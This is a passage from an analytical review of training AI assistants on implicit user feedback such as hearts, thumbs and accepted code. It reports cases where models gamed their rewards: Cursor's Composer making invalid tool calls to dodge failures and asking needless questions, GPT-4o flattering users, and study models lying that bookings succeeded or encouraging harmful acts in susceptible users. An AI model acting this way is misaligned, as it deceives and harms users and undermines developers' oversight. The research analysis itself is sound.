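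The other conditions for a good observational study help somewhat. A company knows how often returning users copied or praised answers in the past, which is a kind of pretest. Zurovac and colleagues accepted close substitutes as pretests, such as a state mathematics test for later SAT scores, so past copying might serve for a study of thumbs-up ratings. Adjusting for past copying would account for users who react to everything, but not for the reason a user who normally picks the fast model switched to the slow one today, and that reason may affect the outcome.

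Local comparisons have the same limit. A company can compare requests that one person made in the same week, which is a much closer match than pupils from the same school district. But if people save the stronger model for harder problems, even this comparison is between hard requests and easy ones.

The text of a request is a very rich covariate and should reveal much about the request's difficulty. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough to remove the confounding. The advertising study gives reason for doubt, because more than 5,000 facts about each user were not enough there. But a prompt is much better evidence of what someone wants from an assistant than browsing habits are of whether they will buy a particular pair of shoes.

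### Randomisation does not change what a reaction means

Random sampling lets a company estimate how a response affects copying, but not how it affects satisfaction. If the assistant in the earlier copying example had chosen between responses A and B at random, with equal probability for every user, the company would still see people copy B more, although A satisfies more of them.

Thumbs ratings have another problem, which is that only some users leave them. Even if users are randomly assigned a response, one response may prompt annoyed users to rate it while the other does not, making the two groups of raters incomparable. The same problem arises in medical trials when more patients drop out of one arm than the other.

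The earlier studies mostly measured outcomes that people cared about for their own sake, such as earnings or deaths. In logs, copies and hearts matter mainly as evidence of something else. Logs therefore fall furthest short of those studies in how well they measure the outcome, which is the one condition that a better record of assignment cannot improve.

### How often a log might pick the worse response

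In Zurovac and colleagues' best design, between 59% and 83% of estimates fell within 0.10 standard deviations of the experimental result, depending on how much averaging went into each estimate. If a log-based comparison were about that accurate, how often would it rank the wrong option higher?

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. If 59% of them lie within 0.10 of zero, their standard deviation is about 0.12, and if 83% do, it is about 0.07. If users' reactions to one option are truly better by 0.10, the log ranks the options wrongly only when its error is below −0.10. Half of the errors that are more than 0.10 from zero are below −0.10, so the chance of a wrong ranking is (100 − 59)/2, or about 20%, in the first case and (100 − 83)/2, or about 9%, in the second.

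Smaller differences are harder to rank. The second column of the table below converts each difference into percentage points for an outcome, such as copying, that occurs 30% of the time on average.

| True difference (standard deviations) | Difference in copy rate (points) | Wrong ranking if errors spread by 0.12 | Wrong ranking if errors spread by 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 43% | 39% |
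| 0.05 | 2.3 | 34% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 4.6 | 20% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 9.2 | 5% | 0.3% |

A company with a mature product may be looking for improvements of a point or less. With differences that small, using the log to pick the better version would be little more accurate than tossing a coin, no matter how many entries the log had.

Applying these figures to assistant logs is an assumption, because they come mainly from studies of schools and job training, and only from the best of eight designs. At a true difference of 0.10, the same calculation puts the chance of a wrong ranking at 36% to 42% for the design that lacks a pretest, a local comparison group and rich covariates. The chance is 7% or less using Zurovac and colleagues' non-Bayesian analysis of the best design, and 27% using the spread of 0.161 that Bernard and colleagues found in development programmes.

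Errors in the estimated effect on behaviour should be much smaller than any of these when one model drew the responses at random and the full context was logged. They could be larger when comparing models that users chose, as they were for Facebook's ads. None of the calculations include the gap between behaviour and satisfaction.

Training on the scores makes errors more harmful than they appear in the table, because it favors the responses that score highest. Suppose an assistant writes eight equally good responses and a reward model scores them with independent errors of typically 0.12 standard deviations. The top-scoring response will look, on average, 0.17 standard deviations better than it is. If the reward model overrates a feature such as length, the assistant learns to produce more of it.

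### Mouse movements and stated preferences

A full test like LaLonde's would train one reward model on an ordinary log and another on the same users' reactions to randomly assigned responses, then compare how the two rank new responses. Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM less directly, by generating reactions from datasets that already had labels. Other researchers have recorded real behaviour along with data they could check it against.

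Chang and colleagues recorded behaviour and stated preference together in their dataset, IFLLM. Paid workers picked a topic they wanted to know more about, asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 comparisons, two language models drawn at random from four answered side by side. The website logged mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second, and workers had to say which answer they preferred before continuing.

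Chang and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict which answer a worker preferred from features such as how long they spent on each answer and how far down they read. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further. The table gives the accuracy of several versions of the model. The last column gives the average gain across eight small language models after the researchers trained them on the predicted preferences, as scored by GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale.

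| Source of the preferences | Accuracy (%) | Gain in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55.5 | 0.12 |
| All behavioural features | 60.7 | – |
| 50 selected features | 64.2 | 0.19 |
| Selected features without gaze | 62.7 | 0.35 |
| Selected features without mouse | 60.9 | 0.11 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The reported improvement from 55% to 64% is probably overstated. Chang and colleagues appear to have chosen the 50 features using all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Features that fit the test comparisons by chance would therefore have been more likely to be selected. The version with all the features avoids this problem, and it improves on the text baseline by about 5 points instead of 9. With 695 comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so even the smaller gain is uncertain.

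Workers also knew they would have to choose, so some of their reading was part of making the comparison. Few people compare two answers side by side when they use an assistant. In another part of the study, workers saw one answer at a time, which is closer to ordinary use, and the behavioural features explained only about 5% of the variation in their one-to-five ratings. Chang and colleagues suspect this is partly because workers rarely changed their rating within a session. When the researchers instead asked whether the current answer was better than the previous one, the selected features predicted the choice 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the text, but from only 248 cases.

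In the last column, training on mouse movements helped three times as much as training on what the workers said, but the two used different training methods, so the gap may not mean that behaviour is better than labels. The method for predicted preferences gave more weight to confident predictions, and the workers' choices came with no measure of confidence. The most accurate predictor produced only about half the gain of the version without gaze, so accuracy on these comparisons is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be.

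All the behavioural versions needed the workers' stated preferences to learn what a long pause or a quick scroll meant. They also need a user's movements as input, so they cannot score a response that nobody has read. Such a model could label far more comparisons than people would be willing to, but in this study it extended a set of labels rather than replacing them.

### Accepted code and time saved

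Stated preference is only a stand-in for benefit. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared both behaviour and ratings with how quickly people finished their work. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. They randomly assigned each person to work with no AI, a model that suggested code as they typed, or a model they could chat to, except for a GPT-4o group that they added later. The models are now very old, but the design is still informative.

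| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat messages with copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Time per task, compared with no AI | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |

Programmers without AI took about 400 seconds per task. GPT-3.5 did best on every measure. Of the two CodeLlama models, people worked faster with the larger one, but a reward model trained on accepted suggestions would have favoured the smaller one. Neither the gap between 5% and 9% nor the saving of 64 seconds was statistically significant. In the chat groups alone, people with the larger CodeLlama were 23% faster than those with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%).

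The programmers' comments suggest why they liked the larger model less. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. People were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it, and statistical corrections try to remove such differences in propensity.

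Replacing the log with deliberate ratings would have led to the same mistake here. Programmers rated afterwards how helpful the model had been, and their ratings put the three models in the same order as the acceptance rates did.

A different passive signal did match the time savings. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama remained more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, perhaps because people often accept a suggestion to look at it properly, then delete it. In 2022, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that acceptance reflected productivity better than persistence did. But they compared both signals with how productive developers felt, while Mozannar and colleagues compared them with time saved. GitHub's *The road to better completions*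 reports both acceptance and the amount of accepted code that developers keep.

A company could therefore choose a better signal by checking several candidates against an outcome measured outside the log. It would need to repeat the check when the product changes. For example, whether code survives for a minute may be a poor measure of an agent that works alone for hours and delivers a finished program.

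### Complaints that AI judges undervalue

The most encouraging direct evidence comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' September 2026 study, described earlier, in which written feedback helped models repair faulty answers. The researchers also varied how much the feedback revealed, which matters because many signals in logs show only that something is wrong. The table shows how much feedback raised the share of planted errors each model fixed, in percentage points.

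| What the feedback said | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9 | 32 |
| What the error was | 6 | 17 |
| Only that there was an error | 3 | 10 |

The last row shows roughly the information a thumbs-down would provide if users gave one exactly when an answer was faulty. This signal helped, but only about a third as much as an explanation of the fix. The benefit was smaller for the stronger model, which could fix most of the errors on its own. Real complaints left more room for improvement, and feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on them from 70% to 89%, though the automatic measure of success was unreliable.

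AI judges often failed to notice the improvement. When a model resolved a real complaint only with feedback, the judge preferred the successful revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B, though some of the other verdicts were ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that judges miss the same errors that models cannot fix alone, and they tested this with planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash compared correct and incorrect revisions by Qwen3-8B. It chose the correct one in 88% of cases where it had fixed the error without help, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback.

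If so, users' complaints contain information that AI-generated labels lack, which is a reason to keep logs in the training data. It is another reason to doubt the AI judges' verdicts on WildReward, RLHI and DRIFT. In this study, revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes, which the judge may have preferred.

Human labels would not necessarily show which revisions are better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare them, but found the task too difficult to be useful because the answers were long, the topics required expertise in many fields, and annotators lost track of small details. A user who ran the faulty command and lost their data would have noticed the error at once.

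## What happened when deployed models were trained on user reactions

A reward model learns from answers an assistant already gives. When developers train the assistant to score highly, its answers change, and the link between a user's reaction and a good answer may change too. For example, if users give hearts to kind replies and most kind replies are also useful, hearts will predict usefulness well until training produces replies that are kind but useless. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each trained assistants on live users' reactions and described the results.

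### Hearts at Meta

Meta calls its method reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF). Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. They adjusted for how much each person used the app on the first day, but people who like an assistant probably give more hearts and come back more often. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a version earning more hearts would keep more users. The paper gives no retention figures for the versions it trained.

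To test their reward model of hearts, Han and colleagues had ten versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Across the ten versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 (95% confidence interval about 0.80 to 0.99) with the change in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. Its scores therefore clearly predicted which versions would earn more hearts.

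That result validates the reward model's prediction of hearts, but the test had no separate measure of whether people were more satisfied. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, giving the heart model's score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training also used two reward models trained on annotators' labels, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). For each prompt, the assistant wrote four responses, and training favoured the one with the highest combined score. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

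| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts per message | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses that contain "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart model still predicted hearts after training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, and real hearts rose by amounts close enough to these that chance could explain the differences. But the new hearts did not come from more helpful answers. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, though these percentages mean little because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 in helpfulness scores means that an annotator would prefer the original version's answer about 52% of the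 time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a fantastic day and said "bye" each time. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. This is reward hacking, but it explains little of the 28%. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, saying it in an extra 2.1% of messages would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%.

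Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone that Han and colleagues found when they read the responses. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies from both heart-trained versions also contained about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The original version's reply includes a question about what is on their mind. The higher-scoring reply has no such question, and instead offers reassurance that tough times are temporary and a list of places to get help. Some users may prefer that, but it gives them less of an opening to talk.

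Han and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on single responses can learn to compare two responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one randomly chosen response from each pair, and trained a classifier to predict whether annotators had preferred it. Its accuracy was only about 3% lower than that of a standard reward model. But recognising the prompt could not help this classifier, as each prompt was equally likely to contribute a preferred or a rejected response, unlike in the heart data, where recognising companionable chat helps a great deal.

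### How certain the gains are

Meta's significance tests treated every prompt as independent, but the company had randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. Some people give hearts freely and others never do. If each user sends m prompts and the reactions of the same user have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

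The 9.7% gain had a p-value of 0.034, which would rise above 0.05 with a design effect of just 1.17. At ten prompts per user, a within-user correlation of only 0.02 would produce that design effect. The 28% gain is much safer, because it would stay significant up to a design effect of about 9. At ten prompts per user, that would take a within-user correlation of almost 0.9, though a few very heavy users could make the design effect larger.

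Counting hearts per message can also mislead if a version changes how many messages people send. Suppose users give a total of five hearts across 1,000 conversations of five messages each, a rate of 0.1%. If early goodbyes shorten the conversations to four messages and users still give five hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Han and colleagues do not report hearts per user, which would show whether this happened.

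Changes in what users ask can even make the worse model score higher in an A/B test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 users of each of two models ask for a routine email, and both models write a usable draft 90% of the time. The better model's drafts are often excellent, so 80 of its 90 satisfied users go on to request something difficult, compared with 10 of the worse model's 90. The better model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the worse model on 30%. Averaged over the two rounds, however, the better model's success rate is 81.1% and the worse model's is 86.7%, because the better model received more difficult requests. Li recommends reporting results for each type of task, along with how the mix of tasks changed.

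### Why another Meta team kept user signals out of the main reward

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different group at Meta, built chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, they trained models to predict several user signals. Two of these signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes, agreed closely with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, but the team still judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

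Their reasons concerned the timing and context of the signals. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did reward the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also gave thumbs at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common, the same bias that produced the goodbyes in RLUF. The ratio of positive to negative signals differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the activity. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Nie and colleagues describe this as a small-scale study and give no results from a chatbot trained directly on the signals.

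The team used annotators' preferences as the main reward, but the model was still over-optimised. For the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning. Reward hacking can therefore happen with human labels too, and here an A/B test on user behaviour detected it. However, annotators had judged which response was more engaging, so the test checked for engagement and not for benefit to the user.

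Correcting the reward did not always correct the chatbot's behavior. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the text given to the reward model, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Thumbs and flattery in GPT-4o

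On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an early statement from the company, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in more detail how OpenAI used that feedback in training.

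OpenAI combines many reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

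To see how this could happen, suppose the combined reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. The honest answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, so tests of each change alone would find nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training begins to favour it.

OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "likely" amplified the shift toward flattery, but it has not published a comparison with a version trained without that data. The episode is good evidence that a reward that includes these ratings can produce flattery, but it gives little evidence of how much they contributed.

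The A/B tests looked good because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and choices between two answers shown side by side. When thumbs ratings are also part of the training reward, an improvement in them mainly confirms that the training worked. Side-by-side choices are preference labels, so users' preference labels evidently gave no clear warning either. That fits the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on agreeable chatbots.

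Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company had to choose between a few people's impressions and positive metrics. It chose to follow the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers knew OpenAI's written standards for the model, which discourage flattery, while users reacted to how an answer felt.

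Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and would let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the A/B test results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

Longer-term signals do not necessarily avoid the problem. Return visits, for example, would probably not have exposed the flattery, given Cheng and colleagues' results. The Decoder reports that OpenAI still relies on returning users as a key measure of success, and that a New York Times investigation documented 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, including three deaths. These cases concern ChatGPT in general, so they cannot show what the thumbs ratings contributed.

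### Training a coding assistant every five hours

Cursor trains on behaviour that is closer to the user's goal than a heart is. Its first such model, Tab, suggests code as people type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

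0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but Tab interrupted them with fewer unwanted ones.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on coding tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the current model. This avoids most of the overlap problem that arises when a company evaluates a new model on an old model's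 log.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or the number of users. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether edits stay in the code is a fairly promising measure, because Mozannar and colleagues found that surviving code matched time savings better than accepted code did.

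Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in its reward. One arose because Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a task has a 20% chance of success. A proper attempt then averages −0.6, while an invalid call counts as 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. This is a new kind of selection bias, in which the model being trained affects which examples go missing. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

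The other gap was that Composer received no penalty for code it had not written. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which is reasonable for a tool that people have not asked for help, but a developer who asks an agent for an edit and gets a needless question has lost time.

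### Do live users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught. In a simulated task, cheating just raises the score, but real users are trying to get something done and will be annoyed, so every reward hack becomes "a bug report".

Cursor's examples support this only partly. Users received the broken calls and the needless questions, yet the reward favoured both for a time. Engineers caught the questions through monitoring, which also works in simulations, without any users. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes how Cursor's monitoring tools caught a later model recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache and decompiling Java code to reconstruct an interface, instead of solving the tasks as intended.

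*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) offers better evidence for the argument. It compares training a video recommender on a reward model's scores with training it directly on live user feedback. In A/B tests, the reward model raised watch time by 0.54% and views by 0.51%, while live feedback raised them by 0.61% and 0.65%. A system can learn to exploit a reward model's mistaken prediction that people will watch a video, but it gets no reward from live feedback unless somebody watches. Part of the difference may have another cause, because the developers could generate fresh recommendations for only 1% of users when training with the reward model.

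Live feedback removes errors in predicting how users will react, but their reactions can still differ from what serves them. The recommender's test measured only time and views, so it could not show whether the recommendations served users. Cursor's argument also holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves.

The condition fails when a user cannot see the fault, because an edit with a hidden security hole stays in the code and draws no complaint. Cursor expects Composer to work alone for hours in future, and thinks feedback will then be rarer but clearer because users will judge a finished result. That seems right for faults that stop a program from running, but feedback on hidden faults could get worse, since a developer who reviews hours of work at once may read less of the code.

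In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of a hidden fault, with language models playing the users. An assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave worse ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training on those ratings, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded.

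The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about completed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, a fault that was harder to recognise. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

### A susceptible 2%

In another of these experiments, simulated users told the assistant about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most gave good ratings to responsible advice. A minority, whose background notes implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds with a method that needs only single responses marked good or bad, as in thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

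Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving other users appropriate advice. This earned high ratings from both groups, whereas treating everyone the same way would have earned low ratings from one of them. The model also learned to target susceptible users without the background notes, when other details identified them.

Average measures can easily miss manipulation of a small group of users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two from the susceptible group, and would include none 13% of the time. An A/B test would probably favour the manipulative model, because ratings from the 2% would rise while other users' ratings stayed the same.

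Adding safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The experiment shows that the harmful behaviour can emerge even if few users reward it. It cannot show how many real users would do so, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. The models are old, though the behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

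Williams and colleagues point out that annotators have an advantage over users because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. When users judge its responses, the model has access to the conversation and any stored notes about the person, the same details that methods such as RLHI use to fit answers to individual users.

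### A small model that learned and then decayed

People at Meta, OpenAI and Cursor watched the results of training. No one did this for Kongsilp's small model, which trained each night on the day's accepted attempts. Most of the 127 runs used a simulated shop and measured progress with an exam, scored from 0 to 100, on tasks the model never trained on.

When the model judged its own attempts, its average score rose from about 13 to 55 in a week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second week. Seeing the user's reaction did not improve its judgments. In year-long runs, models that saw the user's words when judging themselves peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A run that trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. These models mostly learned to complete a purchase, which they had done on only 19% of exam tasks before training. The models whose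 scores collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything.

A separate model that read only the user's reaction was a more stable judge, but it could mistake a polite reaction for a sign of success. Some simulated shoppers thanked the assistant warmly for trying and then left without what they wanted. In three of five runs, the judge accepted between one and three of these failures on the first night. The models in those runs scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and their scores never recovered. Each model had very few other examples to learn from, and after training on the failures, it produced mostly failures for the judge to choose from.

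Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of recorded polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. The four runs that held up for two weeks with this judge scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 on day 60, even though at most a tenth of the attempts they trained on were failures.

The cause of this later decline is unclear. The model may have had too little to learn from, because the stricter judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when true outcomes were used. Training on true outcomes but limiting the model to two attempts a day would test that explanation. A company with millions of users would not have this shortage, and would normally test a model before release, as Cursor does.

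The customer-service runs showed a different problem, which scale alone would not prevent. Even training on true outcomes lowered the larger model's overall success rate from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its successful attempts came from airline requests, where it was already strongest. It improved slightly on those and got worse at retail and telephone support. The pattern is tentative because there were only three runs, but hearts are also spread unevenly across kinds of request.

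## Designs that combine logs with a small labelled or randomised sample

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor all had some check on the reactions they trained on, such as reward models trained on labels or A/B tests before release. Statisticians have developed methods that build such a check into the estimate itself by combining a large, possibly biased log with a small unbiased sample. This sample can be labels for randomly chosen cases, which show how far a log-based prediction is off, or randomly assigned responses, which are free of confounding.

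### Correcting a prediction with a few labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a prediction for every case and use a labelled sample to measure its average error. For example, a company may want to know what share of a million logged answers satisfied the user. A classifier trained on copies and follow-up messages counts 38% of them as satisfying. The company then asks the users who received 1,000 randomly chosen answers, and all of them reply. 52% say they were satisfied, while the classifier counted only 40% of the same answers. The classifier is 12 points too low on average, so the corrected estimate is 38 + 12, or 50%. In general,

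estimate = average prediction over the log + average of (label − prediction) over the sample

The labels alone would have given 52%. The corrected estimate is lower because the classifier rated a larger share of answers as satisfying in the sample than in the whole log, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers. The method doesn't need a model of why users copy answers, whereas Wang and colleagues' ImplicitRM has to learn one from the log.

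*PPI++* (2023) adds a scaling factor, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction over the log − average prediction over the sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the predictions from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For a very large log, the best λ is the correlation between prediction and label, multiplied by the ratio of the labels' standard deviation to the predictions' standard deviation. In the example both standard deviations are about 0.5, so if the correlation is 0.6, the best λ is about 0.6 and the estimate becomes 52 − 0.6 × 2, or 50.8%.

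Combining predictions with labels makes the estimate more precise. A thousand labels with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or 0.0158. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.6 with the labels multiply this by √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8, which reduces it to about 0.0126. Labels alone would need a sample of about 1,560 to match that. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the general rule that the share of labels saved equals the squared correlation. Here that is 36%, so 640 labels with predictions give the same precision as 1,000 without.

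The rule assumes the best scaling and a very large log. If the predictions were left unscaled (λ = 1), the standard error in the example would be 0.0141, the same as with 1,250 labels alone. If the correlation were also 0.4 instead of 0.6, the estimate would be less precise than one from the labels alone. With the best scaling but only 1,000 unlabelled cases in the log, the variance would fall by 18% instead of 36%.

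To avoid bias, the company must also label a random sample of the cases it wants to know about, so it can't use volunteered thumbs ratings as the labels. The predictions must come from a model that was not trained on those labels, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. Otherwise the model will look more accurate on the sample than it is on the log, and the correction will be too small.

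### How many labels could real logs save?

A correlation of 0.6 is high for predictions of what one person prefers. When people choose between two answers and each answer wins half the time, the correlation equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a correlation of 0.6 requires 80% accuracy. The predictors described earlier were much less accurate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as a judge, agreed with 68.3% of about 55,000 human choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The savings below are rough because they assume that each answer wins half the time.

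| Prediction of which answer people prefer | Accuracy (%) | Correlation | Labels saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and gaze, all features (Chang and colleagues) | 60.7 | 0.21 | 5 |
| WildReward-8B on PPE's human preferences | 62.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Mouse and gaze, 50 selected features | 64.2 | 0.28 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 on LMArena's choices | 68.3 | 0.37 | 13 |
| Needed for the worked example | 80.0 | 0.60 | 36 |

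Meta's correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts cannot be used in this calculation because it compares averages over ten versions of an assistant. The formula uses the correlation across individual cases, which is usually far lower.

The relevant correlation also depends on what the company wants to measure. To compare two models on the same prompts, it needs to predict the difference in quality between their answers, which Chen and colleagues note can be much harder or easier than predicting the quality of each answer. A classifier that mainly distinguishes companionable chat from factual questions could predict hearts well for each model but save almost no labels when the company compares the two.

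Prediction-powered inference also corrects only the quantity it estimates, here an average. In the invented copying example near the start, users liked 60% of both factual answers and chat replies, but copied 30% of the factual answers and 1.2% of the chat replies. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that predicts copying would give an average score of 15.6%, and adding the correction of 44.4 points would give the correct average of 60%. But adding 44.4 points to every score would put factual answers at 74.4% and chat replies at 45.6%. A reward model with those scores would still favour factual answers, even though users liked both kinds equally. The company would have to estimate the error separately for each kind of request, with enough labels for each.

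Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method beyond averages to quantities such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. This extension covers a Bradley-Terry model that scores answers by a weighted sum of a few features. Their proof requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, so it does not cover a large neural network.

### A correction that varies from case to case

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, let the correction depend on the recorded facts about a case, and they correct an estimated effect instead of an average. Let ω(x) be the difference the log shows between two treatments for cases with recorded facts x, and let τ(x) be the true effect. The correction is

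η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x)

The analyst estimates ω from the log, as if there were no confounding, and then estimates η from an experiment. If the experiment assigns users to a large or a small model with equal probability, each copied answer from the large model counts as +2, each copied answer from the small model as −2 and each uncopied answer as 0. With copy rates of 60% and 50%, these values average 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10, which is the true effect. A single value is a poor estimate of the effect, but a regression can use thousands of them. The analyst subtracts the estimate of ω from each value, fits a linear function of x to the differences, and adds that function to the estimate of ω for every case.

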